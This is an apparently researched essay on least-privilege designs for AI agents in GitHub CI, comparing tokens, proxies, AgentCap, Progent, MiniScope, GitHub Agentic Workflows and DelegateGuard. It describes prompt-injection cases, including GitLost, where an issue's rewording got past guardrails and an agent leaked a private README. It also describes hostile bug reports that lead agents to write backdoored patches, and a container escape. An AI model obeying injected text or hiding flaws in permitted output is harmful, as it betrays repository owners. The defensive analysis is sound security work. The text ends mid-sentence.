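The most flexible credential GitHub offers for this purpose is an installation token for a GitHub App, a program with its own identity and permissions on GitHub. When the app requests a token, it can limit the token to particular repositories and to some of the app's permissions. According to GitHub, the token can never have more access than the app's installation. This is attenuation, but the app can't narrow permissions further than a whole category, such as `issues: write`.

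| Limit on the agent | Installation token | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| This repository only | Yes | Yes |
| Issues but not code | Yes | Yes |
| Issue 812 only | No | Yes |
| Adding labels but not commenting | No | Yes |
| Only `bug`, `docs` or `question` | No | Yes |
| One use | No | Yes |
| Ten minutes | No, it expires after one hour | Yes |

A proxy and an installation token work well together. The proxy holds a token limited to one repository's issues and enforces the finer limits itself. If the proxy has a bug, GitHub still prevents the token from changing the code. The app's signing key must also stay with the proxy, because anyone who has it can request tokens with all of the app's permissions.

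Giving an agent the installation token directly would be little better than giving it the workflow token. Both tokens cover every issue in the repository, and the workflow token may expire sooner.

### Why an allowed-tools list is not a capability

Agent software usually lets developers list the tools an agent may call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", a confusing name because these are not capabilities in Hardy's sense. The list controls which tools the agent can call, but not which values it passes to them. A list that permits `add_label(issue, label)` permits it for every issue. The software may check that the issue number is a whole number, but it cannot check whether the agent's task involves that issue. When Google's Gemini agent published its key, it used a tool on its allowed list.

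Surapani and colleagues describe least privilege for agents at several levels, including which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, and which object or recipient the call names. An allowed-tools list covers only the first. Mellafe Zuvic read the public code of LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for payment agents to check whether common agent software covers the rest.

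The audited libraries all restricted the available tools, but by default none checked the values in each call against a policy and blocked calls that failed. LangChain looks up the tool the model named and runs it with the model's input. LlamaIndex does much the same, and its description of each tool's inputs specifies only their form. Stripe's toolkit lets developers limit the permitted actions and the key's permissions, but it passes on the amount and customer the model supplied. Developers can add their own checks to LangChain and LlamaIndex, such as human approval. The audit did not cover Stripe's remote servers, which may make further checks.

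Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that called for changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change on a simulated payment system. The same request failed when it went through ScopeGate, a program that compares each call with limits the operator wrote in advance. ScopeGate checks that the policy covers the tool, that restricted values are on an approved list, that any payment is below a ceiling, and that the request is protected against accidental repetition where the policy requires it. It denies any call that fails a check or causes an error in ScopeGate itself.

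ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared bypass attempts. A model acting as the attacker then had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. The model made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate denied them all. In a payment test, ScopeGate also denied all ten unauthorized payouts attempted by an agent running on Latam-GPT, and it allowed all ten legitimate calls. Ten calls are too few to show that false denials are rare, because a system that blocked a fifth of legitimate calls would still have about an 11% chance of allowing all ten.

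The prepared attempts exposed a bug in an early version of the program, which let a special value meaning "not a number" past the payment ceiling because it checked only whether the amount was too high. A proxy for issue 812 would be less prone to such mistakes because it would only have to compare the label with three permitted words.

### Who decides what the task needs?

For issue 812, a maintainer can write the limits in a few lines. Agents with many tools and varied tasks need a more general method. Among three research systems, the limits are set by a person in AgentCap, by a language model in Progent, and by an optimization program with the user's approval in MiniScope. All three check the limits outside the agent's model.

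*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) comes closest to the capability for issue 812. It places a policy engine between the agent and its tools. The engine checks each call against a human-written policy and, if the call passes, issues a signed token. The token is tied to one agent, session, action, resource and declared purpose, and it has an expiry time and a use limit. A gateway checks the token again before the tool runs. In the example policy for a banking agent, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

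AgentCap also checks where important values came from. If the policy protects a payment's recipient, the engine rejects a recipient that appears only in untrusted content, such as a document the agent has read. A triage policy could protect the issue number the same way. The engine would accept 812 because it comes from the event, but reject a number that appears only in the stranger's text.

An agent can pass its authority to another agent, but only for the same action and resource, and without increasing the time limit or the number of uses. This prevents an agent from gaining authority through delegation. It also means that an agent can't narrow a token for all issues to one for issue 812, so the policy engine has to issue the narrow token from the start.

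In Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025) developed, a language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which values. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. The model can propose new rules as the agent learns more. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions, compares the new policy with the old one. If the new policy would allow any additional call, somebody has to approve it. An injection that fools the model writing the rules therefore can't give the agent more authority without that approval.

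Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) designed MiniScope for agents connected to services such as Gmail and Slack. These services divide access into scopes, each of which allows a set of operations. The agent submits its plan, and MiniScope finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every operation in it. With xᵥ equal to 1 if MiniScope selects scope v and 0 if it does not, the program minimizes

Σ cost(v) · xᵥ,

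where the cost of a scope is the number of operations it allows. The user then approves any new scopes. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and adds them to each permitted request, so the agent never has them.

The smallest set may not be unique. If either of two scopes would cover the plan and neither contains the other, the choice depends on how MiniScope assigns costs. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

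A more important limit for CI is that MiniScope can't choose a permission narrower than those the service offers. For issue 812, it would presumably select `issues: write`, which also exposes the other 999 issues. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that an injection can still make the agent use a permitted tool with different values. They chose broad permissions because users who have to approve every detail may stop reading the requests. That trade-off matters less for the triage job, because the proxy can fill in the issue number without asking anyone.

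### How well the systems work

The table shows the results on three simulated benchmarks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office work. InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB) also test agents that use tools.

| System and benchmark | Agent's model | Attack success, without and with the system | Tasks completed under attack, without and with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
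| AgentCap, AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| AgentCap, InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |
| Progent, AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent, ASB | GPT-4o | 70.3% → 3.9% | Little change |
| MiniScope | Several | Not measured | Not measured |

AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o came mostly from gaps in its coverage. Some attacks needed only a misleading answer and no tool call. Others changed a value that the policy did not protect, or introduced a value through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Without an attack, AgentCap lowered the AgentDojo task completion rate by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

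Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also ran Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. It stopped about as many attacks as AgentCap but completed only 59.6% of tasks under attack, compared with AgentCap's 74.9%. They say that Progent's generated rules often limited values too tightly and blocked legitimate calls. Shi and colleagues had found little loss in task completion, but they left out two of the attacks used in the later test. The later result deserves some caution because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao were comparing an older system with their own. Still, overly tight limits are a plausible weakness of rules that a model writes before the agent's findings are available.

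These benchmarks favor the defenses in several ways. The AgentCap evaluation used policies written with access to the benchmark's task descriptions, ran each test once and did not include attackers who adapt to the defense. Shi and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on Progent and found only a small increase in attack success. None of the benchmarks contains a CI machine, which partly explains why AgentDojo predicted so few of GitInject's successful attacks. A check on tool calls can't stop an agent that finds the token on disk and contacts GitHub directly.

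A low attack success rate can also hide authority that the benchmark's attackers never try to use. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this by offering a defense calls that the task doesn't need and recording which ones it would allow. In one AgentDojo task, the agent has to raise a rent payment to 1,200 after reading the landlord's notice. The defense Progent allowed the correct amount, but also 12,000, zero and 0.01. The attacker in that task wants to redirect a different payment, so the attack success rate would not reveal the problem. Counting the outcomes for issue 812 is the same kind of measurement, and the capability allows few enough outcomes to count by hand.

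MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time in tests with synthetic requests for ten real applications. In simulations of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. Zhu and colleagues also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's calendar connector requested scopes that allowed 12 operations when its tools needed only five.

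### When models write the policy

To see whether a model could replace MiniScope's calculation, Zhu and colleagues gave five models each plan and a list of the available scopes, and asked for the least access that would work. The commercial models found the best answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the open models 20% to 34%. Most of the commercial models' errors gave the agent too much access, even though no attacker was involved. Agents make similar mistakes when they choose their own tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases.

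An attacker may also influence the policy. Progent assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which is reasonable for a personal assistant. In a triage workflow, though, the request often consists of the maintainers' instructions with a stranger's issue pasted into them. The model that writes the policy must be given only the maintainers' instructions, because otherwise the stranger's text could influence what the policy allows.

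Mellafe Zuvic's rule would bar models from writing policies, which seems stricter than CI needs. If a model drafts a policy from trusted text and a maintainer reviews it before merging, a stranger has no more influence over it than over the rest of the project's code. The maintainer may overlook a mistake, but correcting it once fixes every future run.

People make mistakes in policies too, so AgentCap includes a program that checks policies for contradictions before anyone uses them. In a sample customer service policy, the program found that no agent could delete a customer's record, because one rule required a permission that another rule forbade the agent to hold at the same time.

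The effort of writing policies is a weaker objection in CI, where a project runs the same few tasks thousands of times, than for a general assistant that might do anything its user asks. Once the maintainers have written the rule for labeling issues, only the issue number changes between runs. Running and securing the proxy is probably more work than writing the policy.

### Tasks whose needs emerge along the way

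Labeling is an easy case because the maintainers know in advance what the agent needs. An agent that repairs a failing test may have to read much of the project before it knows which file to change. It can't finish if its authority is too narrow, but letting it expand its own authority would let an attacker expand it too.

Before any agent opens a file, CapScope uses a model to predict the permissions that the whole task will need from the developer's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code turns the prediction into an upper limit that nothing in the files can raise. In two of the 75 runs, the prediction left out permission to edit the source code, and the repair failed. Five other runs counted as failures for reasons unrelated to this limit, such as running out of time.

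File names are not entirely safe either, because an outsider who proposes a change can choose the names of new files. Bouras and colleagues did not test attacks through file names. In CI, the prediction should therefore use the list of files on the base branch.

Progent instead lets an agent gain authority during a task, with approval. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email. The agent can't know that it will need to post on Slack until it has read the email, so Progent asks for approval to add the Slack tool. Only 6% of policy changes in the AgentDojo tests needed approval. But a CI job may run when nobody is available to approve requests, and approving them all automatically would remove the protection that approval is meant to provide.

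Progent's results suggest that such a job can often manage without expansions. With the first policy fixed for the whole run, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9% to 2.5%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. A CI agent that needs more authority can stop and leave a comment, using a capability that allows only that comment. A maintainer can then start a new run with a wider limit. This delays the work, but fixing a failing test is usually not urgent.

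The maintainers can also set limits on every repair. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends deriving permissions from the developer's task, so that an agent asked to fix a test does not also get write access to the CI pipeline. The agent might be allowed to edit any source file but not workflow files or the configuration files that contain other agents' instructions.

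Running the tests needs a separate safeguard. Tests execute the project's own code, so an agent with permission to run them can also run any code an attacker has added to the project. That code can open files and make network requests without calling the agent's tools, bypassing the proxy. CapScope relies on a sandbox to contain it. On a CI platform, it is simplest to run the tests in a job that has no credentials and pass only their output to the agent.

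## How close do GitHub Agentic Workflows come to this design?

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents such as Claude, Codex and Copilot on GitHub Actions, already keeps write credentials away from the agent. The agent's job has no permission to change the repository, so the agent can only propose a change, which a separate job with its own credentials checks and applies. GitHub calls these staged writes "safe outputs". GitHub's engineers designed the rest of the system around the assumption, stated in *Under the hood*, that an agent "will try to read and write state that it shouldn't".

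### From the workflow file to the label

Suppose the maintainers use this system to label issue 812. They write the agent's instructions in a Markdown file, with settings at the top that list what the agent may read, which websites it may contact and which changes it may propose. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and fixes each third-party action to an exact version. In strict mode, the default, it also refuses to give the agent's job write permissions. It records a fingerprint of the settings so a later check can detect whether somebody has removed a limit.

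When a stranger opens the issue, the workflow checks whether that person may start it. It then cleans the text by disabling mentions that would notify other users, removing links to untrusted sites and truncating very long texts. Cleaning can't remove an instruction written in plain English, because a legitimate issue may contain similar sentences.

The agent runs in a container, which isolates it from other programs on the machine. GitHub aims to keep every secret outside the container, although its specification permits a read-only token inside. The agent's calls to its model go through a proxy that holds the provider's API key. Its requests to read from GitHub go through a gateway to a tool server, which holds the GitHub credential and allows only reading. A firewall blocks connections to sites not listed in the settings.

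Coding agents need the compilers and other programs installed on the machine, so GitHub gives them read-only access to the machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. This is less strict than a capability design, which would list the files to show instead of the files to hide. If another step left a password in a folder that GitHub had not covered, the agent could read it.

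To propose a label, the agent calls a tool that checks the form of the request and adds a line to a file. The tool has no access to GitHub's API, so the issue hasn't changed yet. After the agent finishes, the workflow uploads the file to GitHub's storage for passing files between jobs. A second model looks for signs of an attack. If it finds none, another job downloads the file and checks each proposed change against the maintainers' limits. That job also removes unwanted links and anything that looks like a credential, then adds the label.

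The job that adds the label runs on a different machine from the agent, so an agent that escaped its container, as Depi's researchers got Codex to do, would find no write token. It might find the model key and the read credential, because the proxies that hold them run on its machine. It could also add false lines to the file of proposed changes, but the write job would apply the same limits to those lines.

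### Limits on type, number and target

The October version of GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), still a working draft, defines a separate tool for each type of change. An agent that has only the labeling tool cannot post a comment, close an issue or open a pull request. The maintainers also set a maximum number of changes of each type per run. If the maximum for labeling is one, a stranger who takes over the agent can't use it to relabel the whole repository.

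The target setting determines which issue or pull request the change affects. By default, the target is the one that started the workflow, and the write job takes its number from the event. Maintainers can instead specify a fixed number, or enter `*` to let the agent choose. Just before contacting GitHub, the job compares the final target with the authorized one and stops if they differ, unless the setting is `*`.

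With the default target and a maximum of one, this comes very close to the capability for issue 812. Text in the issue can't redirect the label to issue 7, because the agent's choice of number has no effect. The agent has no token that could remain valid after the task ends. The specification also provides for checks against lists of permitted values, which is presumably how maintainers would restrict the agent to three labels.

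The `*` setting recreates the arrangement at Tymshare. The agent supplies an issue number, as the user supplied a file name, and the write job supplies a token that covers every issue. The write job, now the deputy, is ordinary code that applies the maximum reliably, but it can't check whether a stranger's text determined the issue number. A nightly agent that sorts the day's issues needs this setting because no single issue starts its run. Maintainers can avoid the setting by starting a separate run for each issue, which also gives each requester a fresh agent context.

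Even with the default target, the write job's token covers all issues, because GitHub offers nothing narrower. A bug in the job could therefore change the wrong issue. GitHub recommends a separate job for each type of operation, so that code for labeling issues never has permission to write to pull requests.

GitHub calls the tokens it gives each component "imported capabilities", because a component can do only what its tokens allow. But this is true of any token, and a token that covers every issue is not a capability in Hardy's sense.

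The table separates the authority an agent receives for one request from the authority it has throughout the run. Its entries apply to the default target.

| What the agent can do | How the system limits it |
|---|---|
| Label or comment on the issue that started the run | Granted for this request, up to a maximum |
| Read the repository and other permitted repositories | Ambient for the whole run |
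| Contact approved websites | Ambient for the whole run |
| Use the maintainers' model account | Ambient for the whole run |
| Put harmful or private text in a permitted comment | Filters for known patterns, then a second model's verdict |

Read access is the largest gap. To label issue 812, the agent may need only the issue and a few pages of documentation, but it can read the whole repository and, by default, any public repository. Nobody narrows this access when the issue arrives.

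Access to the model is also broader than the task requires. GitHub warns that the proxy doesn't distinguish the agent from other code in its container, so any program running there may be able to use the account. Hiding the key stops an attacker from stealing it, but the attacker can still run up the owner's bill, as in the GitInject tests.

Some agents keep notes between runs, and these notes could carry a stranger's instructions into a later, more trusted run. GitHub's specification addresses this by storing notes separately for each level of trust.

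### The second model's verdict

A comment can be harmful, or a code change can contain a backdoor, even when it stays within the limits on type, number and target. To detect this, the system relies mainly on a second model. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, the model receives the proposed changes, any code patch and the workflow's original instructions. It then gives a yes or no answer for each of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If any answer is yes, the workflow stops before the write job starts.

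Ordinary filters can catch many credentials by their recognizable format. They are less useful when an agent has altered the credential, as Claude did in Microsoft's test, or when the secret is a paragraph from a private document. A model may detect these cases, but its output is probabilistic, like the first model's decisions.

By default, the agent and the detector use models from the same provider, so they may share weaknesses. Suppose an attack fools the agent 1% of the time and the detector misses 10% of the resulting changes. If these failures were independent, the attack would succeed 0.1% of the time. But if the texts that fool the agent also tend to produce changes that look harmless to the detector, the detector might miss half of them, and the attack would succeed 0.5% of the time. Maintainers therefore can't estimate the combined failure rate by multiplying the two rates without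 testing the models together.

Maintainers can choose a different model for detection, add conventional security scanners or turn the check off. If they turn it off, the limits on type, number and target still hold, because ordinary code enforces them.

According to GitHub's documentation, an error in the detector prevents all writes. In "warn mode", however, writes can still go through. In July 2026, the detector in GitHub's own repository for the system produced no result, and the workflow still created a pull request, with a warning that somebody must review it. Maintainers who rely on the detector need to know which mode they are using.

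### GitLost

GitHub introduced Agentic Workflows in February 2026, according to SC World's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*. In July, Sasi Levi of the security company Noma published GitLost, an attack that used only actions the targeted workflow permitted. The workflow ran in a public repository and started when somebody assigned an issue. Its agent read the issue's title and body, could post a comment in reply, and had read access to other repositories in the organization, including private ones.

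Noma opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent followed the issue's instructions and fetched the README files from one public and one private repository. It then posted both files in a comment on the public issue.

The agent's credential allowed it to read the private file, and its settings allowed it to post the comment. A single comment on the issue that started the run also satisfies the usual limits on type, number and target. Neither permission alone exposes private code, but an agent with both can publish whatever it reads. Keeping the write token in another job did not prevent the leak, because that job posted the comment for the agent.

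GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak, but Levi tried several versions of the request and found one that the model answered instead of refusing. That part of the defense depended on how the model responded to text that a stranger could keep rewording.

Noma demonstrated this in repositories it had set up, and the leak depended on a particular configuration. By default, GitHub lets the agent read only the workflow's own repository and public ones. Maintainers have to add another credential to give it access to other private repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* attributes the leak to an over-permissioned workflow as well as a weak guardrail.

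But the defaults made this mistake easy. Once maintainers had added the credential, the setting for permitted repositories defaulted to "all", meaning every repository the credential covered. A team that wanted its agent to read one private project could expose the others too. Restricting the agent to the current repository would have stopped Noma's attack, whatever the model did.

Levi described the attack to The Register, a technology news site, which received no response from GitHub. Noma had proposed a documentation warning about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it when The Register covered the attack.

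### Integrity filtering and visibility rules

GitHub also has a filter that limits which text the agent sees. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes how the filter assigns a trust level to each issue, comment and pull request, based on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has endorsed the item. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and then from people with no history on the project.

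For public repositories, the default minimum is "approved", according to GitHub's configuration guide. An agent reading through GitHub's tools would therefore see an outsider's issue only if a maintainer had approved it, for example with a label or an emoji reaction. This is a strong defense for an agent that repairs code. But a triage agent has to read outsiders' issues, so its maintainers must either lower the minimum or approve each issue before the agent can triage it.

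The filter could not have prevented the private README from leaking in GitLost. It checks only whether content is trustworthy, and it treats everything in a private repository as approved. Preventing the leak requires a record of which content is secret.

GitHub Next describes a rule for this, taken from research on information-flow control. Each source, destination and agent has a set of secrecy tags. Writing S(x) for the tags on x, the agent may write to a destination only if

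S(agent) ⊆ S(destination).

An agent can read a private repository only if its set of secrecy tags includes that repository's tag. A public issue has no secrecy tags, so the rule would forbid that agent from commenting there. Enforcing the rule wouldn't require checking whether the comment contains anything private, but it would also block harmless comments. When GitHub Next published its explanation, the system recorded these tags but didn't enforce the rule, and GitHub Next acknowledged that the system could not prevent leaks between repositories.

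According to an earlier version of GitHub's documentation, if the maintainers let the agent read "all" repositories, the compiler created a policy that accepted every write, whatever its destination.

On July 12, 2026, six days after Noma published GitLost, GitHub merged a change that lets maintainers opt out of two protections against moving data from private repositories to public places. One makes the gateway restrict the agent to public repositories, which would block GitLost's private read. The other checks the visibility of the place the agent is writing to, which would block the public comment. Either protection should stop GitLost if it works as described.

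The gateway's specification had already defined these protections, so GitHub may have planned them before Noma published. Either way, maintainers now have to opt out to get the unrestricted behavior. One setting turns off both protections, but the compiler rejects it in strict mode. Strict mode still lets maintainers exempt particular tool servers from the destination check, so they can reopen part of the route by mistake.

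### The 2026 security roadmap

Agentic Workflows protect only the agents that run on them. In March 2026, GitHub published a security roadmap for all of GitHub Actions. The planned changes would also help projects that put an agent directly into an ordinary workflow. The table lists the main items relevant to this problem, with target dates counted from March 2026.

| Item | What it controls | Target | Status by December 2026 |
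|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped secrets | Which workflows, branches or environments receive a secret | General availability around September | No confirmed release |
| Egress firewall | Where GitHub-hosted machines can send data | Public preview between September and December | No confirmed release |
| Execution protections | Who and what can start a workflow | General availability around September | Generally available |
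| Dependency lockfiles | Which versions of third-party actions run | General availability around September | Generally available |

Scoped secrets would narrow an agent's authority. GitHub currently assigns secrets to a repository or an organization, so several workflows may have access to the same key. With scoped secrets, maintainers could tie a publishing key to their release workflow, and a triage workflow in the same repository would not receive it. The roadmap also proposes that write access to code should no longer automatically include permission to manage secrets.

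This limit would still apply to the whole workflow rather than to each request. A triage workflow that needs a key for one kind of issue would receive it for every issue, including malicious ones. The separation between the agent and the write job would remain useful.

The egress firewall would also narrow authority by limiting the sites a job can contact. GitHub plans to run it outside the job's machine, so that an attacker who takes complete control of the machine can't turn it off. Maintainers could record a workflow's normal connections, then block all others. The firewall would make it harder to send a stolen key to an attacker's server, but it would not prevent a leak like GitLost, where the data left through a comment on GitHub itself.

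Execution protections mainly restrict who may trigger a run. GitHub describes rules for actors (such as users, roles and apps) and rules for events (such as a pull request or a manual start). Administrators can test a rule without enforcing it to see which runs it would block. GitHub released the protections as a preview and made them generally available by late September, according to its list of Actions releases.

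Under these rules, maintainers can prevent strangers from starting the triage workflow, but then the agent can't respond to strangers' issues. If they let strangers start it, the job has the same permissions as before. The rules can still reduce an agent's indirect authority in some projects. For example, if only maintainers may start the release workflow by hand, an agent elsewhere in the repository should not be able to start it with its workflow token.

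GitHub's default block on `pull_request_target` likewise restricts which events can start a run, without narrowing the token in workflows that still run.

GitHub's dependency lockfiles, which are generally available, fix the exact version of every third-party action, including actions that other actions load. This would help against an attacker who replaces a trusted action, as happened with tj-actions/changed-files. It does not stop prompt injection, because the agent can misuse its tools without any change to the workflow's code.

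GitHub has also released the `cache-mode` setting it had proposed, which lets maintainers deny a nightly triage agent write access to the shared cache. Like scoped secrets and the firewall, this setting narrows what a compromised agent can affect. None of these controls limits a workflow token to issue 812, so maintainers who want that limit still need staged writes or their own proxy.

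## What can still go wrong when the agent holds only the authority it needs?

Labeling issue 812 is safe because the maintainers can list every possible outcome and accept each one. They can't do that when the agent has to write something. Suppose a test fails on the default branch, a stranger has opened an issue describing the bug, and the maintainers want an agent to propose a repair. They give it a capability to open one draft pull request within an hour, and the pull request can change only files in the source directory. Nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready for review, and the capability doesn't let the agent mark it.

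These limits control the agent's actions but hardly restrict what it writes. The choice of label carried two bits of information. A 2,000-character patch written in the 95 printable ASCII characters can carry about 13,000 bits, which is enough for a working fix, a backdoor and an API key.

The agent could therefore stay within its authority and still put malicious code in the patch or publish private data it was allowed to read. Taking away its access to private data would prevent the leak, but it could still put malicious code in the patch.

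### Malicious code in a permitted patch

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a hostile bug report can lead a repair agent to write an insecure patch. They took 150 real bugs from Python projects and had a model write five hostile versions of each report. Every version kept the real bug and added a requirement that looked like ordinary maintenance but would create a security flaw if met. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent's patch contained a working version of the flaw and passed the project's tests.

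The attacks succeeded 48.5% to 54.0% of the time, depending on the model. The agents repaired the real bugs about as often as they did with honest reports, so passing tests did not reveal the flaw. When given the 206 reports that had succeeded against all three original models, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a working repair with the flaw in 85.4% of cases. The researchers had already refined the reports against another model, so a first attempt would probably succeed less often, but an attacker can refine a report in the same way.

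None of these attacks would violate the draft pull request capability. The stranger doesn't need to disguise an instruction, because a bug report is supposed to influence the patch.

Automatic checks missed many of the bad patches. Semgrep, a program that searches code for known dangerous patterns, flagged 32% to 40% of the successful ones. The best detector, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with access to the report, the patch and the scanners' findings, classified 75.8% of cases correctly. The researchers examined 600 attacks that the detecting models had missed, and found that 359 were missed because the model treated the malicious code as part of a legitimate fix or feature. The second model in GitHub Agentic Workflows has to make a similar judgment.

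### Confused deputies that capabilities allow

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) that capabilities don't rule out all confused deputy attacks, although earlier writing had seemed to suggest that they do. The proof required a formal definition of a program free from such attacks.

They model a program as a series of commands, each running with some party's rights, and leave a gap where the attacker can insert any code. The program is free from confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for every storage location the attacker wants to change:

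- The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker inserts.
- The attacker could have written the final value there directly.

A confused deputy attack requires an attacker who can influence a value but can't write it directly. Tymshare's compiler allowed this attack on the billing file because the user could change the file through the compiler but had no right to write to it. Capabilities prevent the attack because the user can't obtain a reference to the billing file to give the compiler.

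Rajani and colleagues give three small programs that remain vulnerable even with capabilities. One copies a value from a location the attacker controls into a protected location. Another writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes or no from the attacker. The last finds a reference to a protected location stored in memory and writes the attacker's value through it. In all three, the deputy already has the reference and the attacker supplies only a value, so checking who may hold which reference doesn't prevent the attack.

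The test-repairing agent resembles the program that copies a value. If the agent puts its patch on a branch in the project's repository, where the stranger can't write, the stranger's report influences the contents of a protected location. The labeling agent resembles the program that writes 41 or 42. The issue's text affects which of three labels the agent adds, and the stranger has no right to add any of them. Under the strict definition, even the agent for issue 812 is open to a confused deputy attack.

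Rajani and colleagues allow for intended influence by letting a programmer endorse part of a program, which exempts that part from the definition. In their example, a compiler charges customers according to the file they submit. The customer affects the bill, but the compiler writes only a correct charge. Maintainers can endorse the labeling agent just as comfortably because they have already accepted every outcome. Endorsing any patch the repair agent might write would exempt the part that worries them.

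The proof also shows that capabilities are enough if, outside the endorsed parts, privileged code never holds a reference to a protected location that the attacker wants to change, and the program's memory contains no such reference at the start. Under these conditions, the deputy can't change anything the attacker couldn't. The researchers concede that these restrictions make their language useless for almost all practical purposes.

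Draft pull requests come unusually close to meeting these conditions, because GitHub already lets strangers propose changes from a fork. If the proxy also opens the agent's pull request from a fork, using an account with no write access to the project, the agent can propose only what the stranger could have proposed. If the `pull_request` event starts the tests, they also run under GitHub's default limits for outsiders' changes, which don't apply automatically to a branch in the project's own repository. The attacker's only gain would be whatever extra trust maintainers place in a patch from their own agent.

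For programs that can't meet the restrictions, Rajani and colleagues propose tracking provenance, the sources that influenced each value. The system labels each value with the least trusted of its sources and checks that the label is trusted enough before the program writes to a protected location. Tracking only direct copying stops the first vulnerable program but not the one that writes 41 or 42, since neither number came from the attacker. A fuller version also marks everything the program writes while following a branch that depended on untrusted data. The researchers prove that this version prevents every confused deputy attack outside the endorsed parts, whatever the program does.

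But full tracking also stops some harmless programs, and this problem is much worse with a language model. Any text the model reads may affect any word it writes, so once the agent has read the stranger's report, the system has to mark the whole patch as untrusted. It must then either block every repair based on an outsider's report or rely on someone to endorse each patch.

### Private data in a permitted pull request

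The definition from Rajani and colleagues concerns what an attacker can change, so it doesn't cover leaks. Suppose the failing test processes a sample file from a private repository, and the maintainers give the agent a capability to read only that file. The stranger's issue could cause the agent to copy the file into its public pull request, as GitLost's issue caused an agent to publish a private README.

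Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, examine how far capabilities can prevent this. DelegateGuard is a program outside the model that checks every action that moves data. Each capability belongs to one agent and specifies a purpose, the labels of the data it may carry (L), the permitted operations (O), the permitted destinations (S) and how many more times agents may delegate it (d). When an agent passes authority to another agent, the new capability must satisfy

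L′ ⊆ L, O′ ⊆ O, S′ ⊆ S and d′ < d,

and its purpose must fall within the original one. If someone revokes a capability, every capability derived from it stops working too.

If trusted software assigns the labels and every action passes through the check, these rules prevent several attacks whatever the model does. The agent can't send data to a destination outside its capability, send a kind of data the capability doesn't cover, give a helper more authority than the agent itself has, or continue after someone cancels the task. In ten attempts to act after cancellation or to send the wrong data to a permitted destination, a plain list of permitted destinations allowed all ten, while DelegateGuard blocked them all.

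The researchers also tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on five simulated office tasks containing prompt injections. Without restrictions, it leaked data in 38 of 45 attacked runs. With DelegateGuard, it completed all 45 ordinary runs and leaked data in none of the attacked runs for four of the tasks. It still leaked data in all nine attacked runs of the fifth task, a code review, where the agent had read about an undisclosed vulnerability and had permission to post a public review comment.

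Proposition 1 in the paper explains why. Suppose a monitor decides whether to allow an action by checking the agent, purpose, operation, data labels, destination and chain of delegation, but not the content or its length. If it allows a harmless comment at a destination that outsiders can read, it must also allow a comment that contains a secret but is identical in every respect the monitor checks. An outsider can then read the secret.

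How much this result matters depends on who assigns the labels. In the paper's hardest tests, the untrusted agent declared its own labels, so it could describe a secret as ordinary text. If trusted software assigned accurate labels, the monitor could block all data labeled private from public destinations. The proposition would then apply only to secrets whose labels the capability permits. But the test-repairing agent may need the private sample to write its public patch, so a rule that blocks everything derived from the sample would also block the repair.

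Another approach is to inspect the content. In the same study, an output filter stopped all 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the agent's authority, while DelegateGuard let three through. But the filter also blocked four of five legitimate actions, and it had been given the exact secret to look for, an advantage that a filter for real private data would not have.

The results also depend on what the person writing the capability chooses to allow. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one external destination to the capability for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though DelegateGuard enforced the capability correctly.

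### Tracking data through the agent

Information-flow control applies the idea of provenance to agents. It labels data for secrecy as well as trust, and ordinary code checks the labels before each tool call. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses these checks and also divides the work between two models. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), this "dual LLM" arrangement keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. Otherwise, the labels on that context would soon become too restrictive for the agent to do much.

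For the failing test, a system of this kind would work roughly as follows:

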